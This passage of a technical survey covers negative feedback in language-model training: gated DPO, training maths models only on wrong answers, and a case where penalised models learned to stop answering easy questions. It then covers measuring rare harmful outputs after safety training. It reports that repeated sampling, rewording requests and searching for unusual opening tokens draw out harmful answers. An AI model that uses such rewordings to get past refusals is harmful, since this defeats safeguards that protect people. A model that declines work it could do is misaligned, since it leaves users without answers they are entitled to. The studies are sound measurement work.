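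The size of the fall in a good answer's probability is therefore a poor guide to the damage. In the one-word runs, Llama-3-8B lost nearly all its probability on *Yes* without harm, because it still said yes in another spelling. The probability of *Sure* fell less but did more harm, because some of it went to *No*. A safety developer has to check which answers gain probability, which can't be learned from a rising margin.

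### Weakening the push on improbable answers

Several remedies reduce the penalty on a rejected answer once it has little probability left to lose. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, attributes squeezing to rejected answers that are already easy for the model to reject. DPO's own weight, 1 − σ(m), often shrinks too little to make the effect of these answers on training negligible.

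Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected answer's part of the margin by a gate, g, which depends on how likely the answer currently is:

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

Here s is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. At s = 0.20 the gate is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as in DPO. The gate falls to 0.5 at s = 0.10 and to 0.007 near zero. The penalty in unlikelihood training also fades as the penalised text becomes rare, but the gate keeps nearly the full penalty until the answer is close to the threshold. A second version sets s to the tenth percentile of the answer's token probabilities and uses a threshold of 0.005. Its gate never falls below 0.44.

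They compared both versions with DPO and four other methods on Pythia-410M and Anthropic-HH. Extended fine-tuning, Ren and Sutherland's own remedy, first trains the model on both preferred and rejected answers so that the rejected ones are less improbable when DPO starts. DPO-Shift weakens the penalty on the rejected answer in every pair, following a fixed schedule. IPO trains towards a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the reward implied by the model's probabilities towards a fixed target. The table gives average changes in log-probability.

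| | Gap between answers | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate on the whole answer | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate on the least likely tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

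With the gate on the whole answer, the log-probability of rejected answers still fell by 7.31, making them about 1,500 times less likely. So the gate weakened the suppression of rejected answers but left it strong, and the preferred answers rose. The fall in unrelated answers is weaker evidence of damage, since a model should rarely give an unrelated answer anyway.

The gate also strengthens the positive half of the update. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer's log-probability has not changed, and the rejected answer's has fallen by 30. Under DPO, the weight shared by both pushes, 1 − σ(m), is then 0.047, so both have nearly stopped. With the gate at 0.007, the margin stays close to its starting value and the shared weight is 0.495. The push on the preferred answer is then about ten times as strong as under DPO, and the push on the rejected one is about one-fourteenth as strong. Mouiche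 and Bahi acknowledge that the gate strengthens the positive push, and found that it slowed the decline of the shared weight in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Because the gate changes both pushes, their results do not show that a gentler penalty would be safe without a reward.

The threshold also matters. At 0.03, the whole-answer gate hardly operated on Pythia-410M when combined with extended fine-tuning, and preferred answers fell by 5.42.

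### Adding a likelihood term

A more direct remedy adds ordinary training on the preferred answer to the DPO loss:

−log σ(m) − λ log p(y⁺)

This extra term is positive feedback with strength λ. Razin and colleagues show that it adds a non-negative amount, λ‖∇log p(y⁺)‖², to the rate at which log p(y⁺) changes. log p(y⁺) can still fall if the rest of the loss lowers it by more. In the refusal experiment, the extra term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES raised refusals more. Filtering applies DPO's existing rewards and penalties to pairs where the two conflict less, without adding a new reward.

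Keeping the preferred answer likely does not necessarily keep other good answers likely. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times on preference pairs about company filings, with λ at 0.5 and log-probabilities averaged over each answer's length. The preferred answers stayed almost as likely as before, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely. Per token, the rejected answers became about 1.2 million times less likely when measured in the compressed number format used for training, and roughly 400 times less likely when measured at higher precision.

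Yuan then tested three tasks with exact answers. Accuracy fell by only 0.55 percentage points on extracting details from a filing, which the preference pairs did not cover. It fell by 3.52 points on choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs, which the pairs did cover, and by 30 points on sorting queries under one of five labels, which was also absent from the pairs. The drops in the log-probability of the correct answers followed the same order, at 0.15, 1.04 and 1.47 per token.

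The rewards, rather than the penalty, may have caused the 30-point drop. Most of the preferred answers were around 200 words of prose, so rewarding them could have taught the model to write at length on the sorting task, which required a single label. Yuan ran no version without the likelihood term and does not attribute the drop to either half of the training.

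## Training a maths model only on its wrong answers

Preference training pairs every penalty with a reward. Mathematics allows a cleaner test of penalties alone, because a program can check each final answer against the correct one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, the program scores each right answer +1 and each wrong one −1, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Zhu and colleagues trained only on the right answers in one run and only on the wrong ones in another.

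The researchers trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each batch contained eight sampled answers to each of 1,024 problems. For comparison, they also trained with PPO and GRPO, which use both correct and incorrect answers. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of all the sampled answers to the same problem, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards.

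The wrong-only run used almost purely negative feedback. Its only other signal was a small bonus, included in every run, for keeping the model's predictions varied. The two one-sided runs had no KL penalty because they worked better without it.

### Accuracy in one attempt and in many

The main measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k independent answers is right. To estimate it for one problem, the researchers sampled n answers, counted the c right ones and calculated

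pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. If one of four answers is right, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 depends much more on rare right answers. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, that problem adds 0.01 to the pass@1 total but 0.92 to the pass@256 total. A model that loses its rarer solutions can therefore improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@256.

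The table gives the results for the 7B model on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a much harder competition. The last row shows a weighted variant that keeps a tenth of the reward for right answers.

| | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
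| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted variant | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, penalising wrong answers raised pass@1 by 12.5 points without lowering pass@256. Rewarding right answers raised pass@1 by 10.9 points but lowered pass@256 by 5.7. With just four attempts each, the original model already did better than the model trained only on right answers. On AIME at pass@256, the wrong-only model solved two more problems than the original and three more than the right-only model. These scores agree with the MATH results but are much less certain, because AIME has only 30 problems. At pass@1, the right-only model did best on AIME.

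The Qwen3-4B results show why penalties could work without any example of a right answer. In its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering, the model already solved 94.5% of the MATH test problems in one attempt. The researchers trained it in its non-thinking mode, where penalties alone brought pass@1 to 94.0% and GRPO brought it to 93.9%. Rewards alone did not improve the model, and on MATH they made it significantly worse. Earlier training had given the model good ways to reason, and the penalties in effect moved probability back to them.

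The researchers also tracked entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. On held-out problems, the wrong-only model's entropy stayed close to the original's throughout training, while the right-only model's fell quickly. PPO and GRPO were in between. The right-only model's accuracy on its single most likely answer rose fast, then levelled off, and the other methods overtook it.

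### The token-level explanation

Zhu and colleagues explain these results through the negative gradient, which lowers the logit of each token in a wrong answer and raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their probabilities. They see three advantages. The gradient lowers a token's logit less as its probability approaches 1, so the model keeps ordinary grammar even when that grammar appears in wrong answers. The probability taken from a penalised token goes to alternatives that were already plausible under the model. Training also stops updating on a problem once the model stops getting it wrong.

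As in the dog example, the most likely alternative gains the most probability. In mathematics, this helps if that alternative is correct and hurts if it is another common mistake.

The formula in the paper's analysis also differs from the loss used in training. In the analysis, the push on a penalised token with probability p is p(1 − p), which is tiny for a rare token. The training loss divides each token's probability by its value at the time of sampling, which cancels the first p and leaves 1 − p, so a rare wrong token gets almost the full push. Very likely tokens are still protected, because 1 − p approaches zero as p approaches 1.

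A more serious problem is that the same account fits training on right answers. Every answer is either right or wrong, so

P(wrong) = 1 − P(right)

Raising P(right) and lowering P(wrong) are therefore the same goal, with the same gradient. If training could sum over every possible answer instead of sampling a few, the right-only and wrong-only runs would take identical steps.

Suppose a problem has four possible one-token answers. A and B are right, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10, and C and D are wrong, with probabilities 0.50 and 0.10. The table shows how each sampled answer changes the logits. The averages count a discarded sample as no change.

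| | Chance | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Reward B | 0.10 | −0.30 | +0.90 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| *Average, right answers only* | | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Penalise C | 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Penalise D | 0.10 | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.50 | −0.90 |
| *Average, wrong answers only* | | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.20 | −0.04 |

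Under both methods, the right answers rise on average in proportion to their probabilities, and A's lead over B grows. Redistribution according to the model's prior beliefs therefore can't by itself explain why one run kept its variety and the other lost it. The identity also applies to the weighted variant. With a weight of λ on right answers, the exact gradient is 1 + λ times the gradient of P(right), so the step is longer but in the same direction.

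### What makes the two runs differ

The single samples in the table suggest one cause. Rewarding A lowers B, even though B is also right, while penalising C or D raises both A and B. Real training samples only eight answers per problem, and B would be missing from about 43% of such groups. In those groups, rewards for A lower B, while penalties on C and D raise it. The averages still agree because the right-only run gives B a large boost the few times it appears. But depending on rare, large boosts makes that run much noisier, and a solution that becomes too rare to sample stops getting them.

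The difference is clearest on a problem the model always solves. Suppose it uses two correct methods equally often. The wrong-only run has nothing to penalise, so it leaves both unchanged. The right-only run gives more reward to whichever method happens to appear more often, which makes that method more likely to appear next time. Chance alone can then eliminate the other method. When GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded the answers 1 and 2 equally, nearly every run similarly settled on one of them.

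Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, derive this sampling effect for complete answers. Let S be the sum of the weights that training gives to the sampled answers, positive for rewards and negative for penalties. The logit of any answer y then changes by

step size × (weight of y, if sampled − S × p(y))

Training only on rewards makes S positive, which lowers the logit of every unsampled answer. With only penalties, S is negative and those logits rise, including those of wrong answers. GRPO's weights always sum to zero, so it leaves the logits of unsampled answers unchanged. This ordering matches the entropy curves, where GRPO lies between the reward-only and penalty-only runs. The formula treats each answer's logit as separate, but in a real network, training on one answer also changes others through shared parameters.

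Repeated updates and clipping are a second possible cause. Zhu and colleagues divided each batch into smaller ones, so the later updates used answers from a slightly older version of the model. Clipping keeps these updates moderate. The loss stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20% since sampling, and stops penalising it once its probability has fallen by 20%. A token from a right answer that starts at a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but one that starts at 0.90 never does, because its limit would be 1.08. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens but not for common ones in the right-only run. In the wrong-only run, both rare and common tokens can reach the limit.

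The third cause lies in how the loss treats length. As printed, it divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, T. This breaks the identity even for exact gradients. Subtracting the wrong-only update from the right-only one leaves

average of (1/T) × ∇log p(y)

which is the gradient of the average of 1/T. Compared with the wrong-only run, the right-only run therefore has an extra push towards short answers. If the training code divided by a fixed number instead, this difference would disappear.

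Neither group varied these causes one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Yu and colleagues did test a simpler explanation, that penalties help only because they keep entropy high. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a "negative-dominant" version of GRPO, which divides the weights of right answers by ten, and then with ordinary GRPO plus an entropy bonus large enough to produce nearly the same entropy (0.758, compared with 0.742).

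| | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@16 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.5 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Negative-dominant GRPO | 77.2 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 75.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |

The entropy bonus made the model worse at every k, and its more varied outputs were often repetitive, so high entropy alone doesn't produce the benefit. The comparison with ordinary GRPO is less certain, because GRPO's pass@256 on MATH is 95.0 elsewhere in the same paper, which would put it slightly ahead of the negative-dominant version.

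### Runs that collapse

Zhu and colleagues report that performance declines noticeably when a model trains only on its wrong answers for hundreds of gradient steps. They conclude that stable long training may need some reward for right answers. The weighted variant did not show this decline. It also matched PPO's pass@1 on MATH and had the best or joint-best AIME score at every k above 1. The researchers suggest that penalties alone might serve as a warm-up before ordinary training.

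They list two other limits. Their experiments focused on Qwen models, which start with unusually strong mathematical abilities, and their rewards only marked answers as right or wrong. Yu and colleagues provide some evidence from a model in another family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Negative-dominant training kept more of that model's original pass@256 than the other versions did, but the score still fell below the original.

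A small reward does not guarantee stability. Yu and colleagues ran negative-dominant training more than once with identical settings. One run stayed relatively stable, but another collapsed after about step 78. In the collapsed run, the number of problems with only wrong sampled answers swung widely and rose above 110, and accuracy dropped sharply.

This seems to conflict with the stability of Zhu and colleagues' weighted variant, which also cut the reward for right answers to a tenth. But the two methods balance rewards and penalties differently as the model improves. In GRPO, the total reward within a group equals the total penalty, so dividing the rewards by ten makes the total penalty ten times the total reward on every problem. The weighted variant gives each right answer 0.1 and each wrong one −1. If a model solves a problem seven times in eight, the total reward is 0.7 and the total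 penalty is 1. Above about 91% accuracy, the total reward is larger. The weighted variant therefore shifts towards positive feedback as accuracy rises, which may keep it stable.

Yu and colleagues offer another explanation for the collapse. Negative-dominant training raises each answer's logit in proportion to its probability, so they argue that a very confident wrong answer can gain more from this rise than it loses from its penalty. However, their derivation assumes that each sampled answer appears only once. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.5 would appear about four times in a group of eight, and on average its penalties would outweigh the rise. It could still gain when a group happens to contain too few copies of it, but this would be due to chance in sampling rather than a systematic effect.

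Their remedy gives right answers more weight as the model's average reward rises. Adding only this adjustment to GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH from 76.5 to 77.6 and pass@256 from 95.0 to 97.0. The best results thus came from using mostly negative feedback early and a growing share of positive feedback later.

Adding other goals to the penalty can also destabilise training. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for short right answers and also made the score of wrong answers depend on their length. Even with a weight of 0.01 on the length of wrong answers, training collapsed, and accuracy on a MATH test set fell from 88.8% to 65.8%. But one of two runs without that term also collapsed, to 59.6%, so the term can't be the only cause. The paper's formula and explanation are also inconsistent about whether the term penalised short or long wrong answers.

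### Wrong answers that contain right steps

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may contain nine correct steps and one mistake. The program checks only the final answer, so training penalises all ten steps. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how this affects right answers. They sampled eight answers per problem and kept only problems with a mix of right and wrong ones. They then applied a single GRPO update for one problem, recorded how much the log-probability of its right answers changed, and reset the model before the next problem. They also ran a version of the experiment without the penalties.

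With the penalties, many right answers became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. The declines were most common in the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Without the penalties, the gains were often several times as large. Deng and colleagues call this weak or negative response *lazy likelihood displacement*. It resembles the fall in the probability of preferred answers under DPO, but here the model had just produced all the answers itself, so fresh samples don't prevent the problem.

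The right answers that gained least tended to belong to problems where a penalised answer was almost correct, or had the correct result in the wrong format. Deng and colleagues' theory explains this in a similar way to Razin and colleagues' formula for longer answers. A penalty harms a right answer more when the model's hidden embeddings in the right and penalised answers are similar, as they are when the answers share steps. Zhu and colleagues' first advantage protects only shared tokens whose probability is already close to 1, so it doesn't protect a correct step with a probability of 0.6.

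But a model can improve even when right answers gain less likelihood, because the gain is measured only on the right answers the model happened to sample, and the model may move probability to others. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, leaving out the penalties lowered average test performance by 1.3%, and some right answers gained less likelihood without the penalties than with them. Deng and colleagues therefore kept the penalties but weakened them on the tokens that most reduced the likelihood of right answers. Their method outperformed GRPO on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

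Near misses may still be the most useful wrong answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which near misses gave a much stronger training signal than random wrong answers. To produce many near misses, Di, Han and colleagues trained a separate model with a reversed reward, given for convincing, well-formatted solutions that ended in the wrong answer. They then used DPO to train other models to prefer their own right answers to these solutions.

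Training on pairs of right and wrong answers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores by an average of 2.03% across seven benchmarks, compared with the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning. It was the only way of using wrong answers that beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three models tested. Because every pair contained a right answer, the result is weak evidence about the effect of penalties alone. The right and wrong answers also came from different models, so the model being trained could have learned from differences in style as well as from errors.

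These results are compatible with those of Deng and colleagues. A near miss shares most of its text with a right answer, so the differences between them show where the mistake is. When a reward for the right answer offsets the penalty on the shared steps, the remaining penalty falls mainly on the mistake. Without that reward, the penalty also falls on the shared steps.

### When the model can decline to answer

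In all these experiments, the model could avoid a penalty only by giving a right answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, studied what happens when it can also decline. Some developers now score a right answer +1, a wrong one −λ and a refusal to answer 0, to discourage models from making things up. If q is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering has an expected score of

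q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

so the model should answer whenever q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 4.5, for example, it should answer when it is at least 82% likely to be right.

Gradient training can instead produce a model that never answers. Let p be the probability that the model answers, and v the logit that controls it. The expected score is then p × [(1 + λ)q − λ], and its derivative with respect to v is

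p(1 − p) × [(1 + λ)q − λ]

This derivative approaches zero as p does. On a question the model would get right 95% of the time, with λ at 4.5, the push towards answering is 0.18 when p is 0.5 and about 0.000015 when p is 0.00002. When p is that small, the model almost never answers, so training produces almost no examples in which answering raises its reward.

A KL penalty should pull the model back towards its original behaviour. But if v₀ is the original logit, the derivative of that penalty is

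p(1 − p) × (v − v₀)

which contains the same vanishing factor. This is for the usual reverse KL, with the trained model placed first. With the original model first, the derivative is p − p₀, where p₀ is the original probability of answering. It does not vanish as p approaches zero, so the order of the two distributions decides whether the model can recover.

The collapse also requires that answering every question loses points on average, and that the same weights control whether the model answers each one. Training on questions the model would usually get wrong then makes it less likely to answer any question, including easy ones.

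Che and colleagues tested this on short factual questions rather than mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy questions, which it usually got right, and hard ones, which it usually got wrong, and restricted its first token to a choice between answering and refusing. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. The model still had the knowledge, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

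A control run supports this explanation. It removed the reward signal from the difficult questions but kept their KL penalty, and the median probability of answering stayed at 1.000. By the end of training, the size of the reward gradient was zero in the collapsed model and 108 in the control. The KL gradient in the collapsed model was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A model that stops answering can recover. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps before recovering. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, although the mean reached only 0.65. A developer watching the average score would have had little warning of the collapse at either model size, because the score rises towards zero as the model stops giving wrong answers.

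This training also rewarded right answers, so it was not purely negative. The problem arose because the model could decline to answer and was never penalised for doing so. Che and colleagues' solution is to make the model answer every question during training and state its confidence. The developer then withholds low-confidence answers after training. With this method, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

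### From wrong answers to harmful ones

The 2026 *via negativa* argument, named after a Latin term for describing something by what it is not, is that negative constraints are structurally better than positive preferences for aligning AI systems. The argument has some merit. People can check whether a reply breaks a prohibition without agreeing on an ideal reply, and a penalty on fresh samples stops once the violations stop. Zhu and colleagues also show that penalties can preserve variety that rewards destroy.

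But the benefit in those results must come from how training samples and processes the answers, not from a structural advantage of negative feedback, because the exact positive and negative gradients are identical in that setting. Without some positive reward, the benefit also lasted only a few hundred steps. The chat experiments offer little more support, since D2O needed the model's own careful replies as a positive target.

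The identity itself fails for harmful outputs. In mathematics, everything that isn't wrong is right, so lowering the probability of wrong answers must raise that of right ones. With harmful outputs, the remainder includes useful replies, unnecessary refusals, evasions and gibberish:

1 − P(harmful) = P(useful) + P(harmless but useless)

Penalizing harmful outputs raises the total probability of all other outputs but does not control how that probability is divided among them. Che and colleagues' model is an example of how badly it can be divided, even when training also rewards right answers.

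Wrong answers are also common. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B did as well on its training problems as on the test, its first batch of 8,192 answers would contain about 3,000 mistakes, enough to penalise many kinds of error at once. A chat model that gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts would produce fewer than one on average in a batch of that size, and 44% of batches would contain none. The penalty would apply to almost none of its replies, however much damage a harmful one could do.

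Marking the replies is also harder, because a mathematics problem has an answer key, whereas a judge of harm has to recognise dangerous advice in any wording. When harmful replies are rare, even a good judge can penalise mostly harmless ones. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and a judge catches every harmful reply but also flags 1% of harmless ones, about 99% of the penalties fall on harmless replies. If an answer checker wrongly failed 1% of the right answers in the mathematics batch, fewer than 2% of the penalties would fall on right answers.

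## Measuring the harmful outputs that remain after safety training

A safety test that asks each question once will almost always miss a harmful reply that appears once in 10,000 attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) therefore asked the same questions thousands of times. They gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. They left out the jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a refusal.

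Each model first gave one greedy answer to every request, choosing the most likely token at each step. It then gave 10,000 answers sampled from its probabilities. A second model judged the answers. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
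| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B does not mean that 74% of its answers were harmful. A request counts the same whether it draws one harmful answer or thousands. If each answer to a request is harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful output is 0.01% for one attempt and 63% for 10,000 attempts. A model could therefore refuse almost every time and still score badly in the right-hand column. Even 10,000 refusals in a row don't show that p is zero, because the usual 95% confidence interval for that result extends to about 1 in 2,700.

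The developers of all five models trained them with good answers as well as penalties, so these figures measure the harmful output that remains after ordinary safety training, not the effect of penalties alone. Angell and colleagues did not test earlier versions of the models, so the figures don't show how much harmful output the training removed.

### Errors by the judge

The judge was a Gemma-2B model that the benchmark's makers had fine-tuned for this purpose. It scores each answer on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues counted 0.75 or more as harmful. The judge's mistakes add up over repeated attempts, as harmful answers do. The next table applies the formula above to a model that never answers harmfully and a judge that wrongly flags a fixed share of that model's answers.

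| Judge's false-positive rate | Requests flagged after 100 answers | Requests flagged after 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A judge that is right 99.99% of the time could thus produce a figure close to Qwen's from refusals alone. Angell and colleagues report no false-positive rate for their judge and no human check of the answers it flagged, though they list judge error as a limitation. An ordinary validation would not have settled the matter, because even if the judge had passed all of 1,000 answers that people had read and found harmless, its error rate could still have been 1 in 1,000.

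The Olmo result limits how much judge error could explain. Even if every flagged Olmo answer was a mistake, an error rate of about 2 in 100,000 would be enough to explain the 17.9%, and the same rate would account for at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. But this assumes that the judge errs equally often on every request and every model, and Llama may write more borderline answers than Olmo does. Angell and colleagues print one such answer from Llama, which offers general information, warns that the activity is illegal and then lists steps "for educational purposes". The judge gave it 0.75, the lowest score that counts as harmful.

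A person could confirm that a request drew at least one harmful answer by reading its flagged answers until they found a harmful one. For Olmo, that would mean checking only 56 requests. Without such a check, the large differences between the models and the steady rise with more samples are more believable than the exact percentages.

### Estimating a rare event from fewer samples

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and rarer events need even more. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a second model that produces harmful ones much more often, then correcting for the difference. If p(y) is the probability of answer y under the model being tested, q(y) its probability under the second model, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from k samples is

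(1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

The correction works because the second model produces y with probability q(y), which cancels the q(y) in the denominator. Each harmful answer therefore contributes p(y) on average, and these contributions add up to the probability of a harmful answer under p.

In the dog example, the tested model gives *poison* a probability of 0.01. Suppose the second model gives it 0.5. About half the second model's samples are then *poison*, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the average over all samples is about 0.01. With 100 samples, the typical error of this estimate is 0.001. Sampling 100 answers directly from the tested model has a typical error of 0.01, as large as the probability being estimated, and 37% of such runs contain no *poison*. Direct sampling would need about 9,900 answers to be equally accurate.

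The second model has to produce every kind of harmful answer that the tested model produces. Suppose the 0.01 is split equally between *poison* and *trap*, and the second model gives *poison* 0.5 but *trap* only 0.0001. In about 90% of runs with 1,000 samples, *trap* never appears and the estimate is about 0.005, half the true value. When *trap* does appear, its weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 0.055. The estimates still average 0.01 over many runs, but a single run will probably give a number that is too low, with no sign that anything is missing.

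Angell and colleagues' estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples, though they used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where direct sampling would find nothing 95% of the time. However, they left out requests for which the direct count was zero, so the comparison does not test the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. An estimate that small could mean that harmful answers are extremely rare or that the second model missed the usual kind of harmful answer. The method also requires the exact probability that the tested model gives each answer, and the version Angell and colleagues used requires the model's weights. Outsiders can't apply it to a model they can reach only through a website.

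### Reworded requests and new ones

Because the estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could test many wordings of each request. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each of 309 requests without trying to trick the target model. Grok-3 refused to reword the other four. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one request, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst of the 25 versions.

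They checked this directly on 100 of the requests, sampling 100 answers to each. The table shows how many requests received at least one harmful answer.

| | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

At 100 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags 2 in 100,000 answers would flag only about 0.2% of requests, so random mistakes by the judge cannot explain these increases. Some rewordings may have changed what the request asks for. At least one turns a question about how to do something into a question about how it happens, which a model could reasonably answer as social science.

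A penalty on harmful answers to one wording may therefore say little about the next. To forecast the risk from requests that no one has tested, Angell and colleagues used the spread of their estimates. Let F(t) be the share of tested requests whose probability of a harmful answer is t or less. If new requests come from the same source, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ

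If 1% of tested requests exceed t, for example, a batch of 300 new requests has a 95% chance of containing at least one that does. Jones and colleagues made similar forecasts in 2025, but to avoid sampling, they measured the probability of one hand-written harmful reply. This is a poor proxy for the probability of any harmful reply when harmful advice can take many forms, as with the ten phrasings of *poison*.

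The forecasts worked well when Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict new wordings of familiar requests, which is much easier than predicting new kinds of request. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any risk higher than the highest one tested. Estimating higher risks requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, which Jones and colleagues took from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare events such as record floods.

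### Guaranteed bounds

An estimate can be too high or too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. They treat the possible answers to a request as a tree in which each branch adds one token with a known probability, so they can calculate the exact probability of any opening. They then search for openings that already count as harmful and add up their probabilities to get the lower bound.

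Each answer is counted at most once, and unexplored branches can only add to the total, so the total is always a lower bound. Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activity to guess which branches are worth exploring. A bad guess wastes computing time but doesn't invalidate the bound. In one experiment, the search found an odd first token that ordinary sampling would almost never choose, after which the model gave harmful answers.

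The bounds were very loose. Nazeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 tokens of computation for each of four requests, one to Phi-4 and three to Llama-3.2-3B. The models sampled each token from the ten most likely. The guaranteed lower bounds ranged from 1 in 44 trillion to 1 in 2.4 million. The upper bounds, estimated by ordinary sampling at 95% confidence, ranged from 5% to 26%. They were high mainly because 1,000 tokens allow very few sampled answers, about a dozen in the worst case.

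A positive lower bound proves that a model can give a harmful answer. Developers usually want to show that harmful answers are rare, which requires an upper bound, and this method gives no better upper bound than sampling does. To show with the same confidence that a probability is below 1 in a million, a developer would have to sample about 3.7 million answers and find no harmful ones.

The guarantee also depends on how well harm is defined. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so a refusal that mentioned one of those words would count as harmful. The method also assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. This holds for a word list, but a human judge might not consider an answer harmful if it later corrected itself.

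The measured rate of harmful output also depends on decoding settings such as temperature. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a value below 1 shifts probability from rare tokens to likely ones. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of *poison* in the dog example falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,600 without any training. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one request at two temperatures and found no harmful answers at 0.7 but four at 1.0.

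### Frontier models in ordinary use

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence, on much larger models. OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. It then counted undesired behaviour in the new replies to forecast how often that behaviour would occur after release. In the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety tests give little evidence about this frequency.

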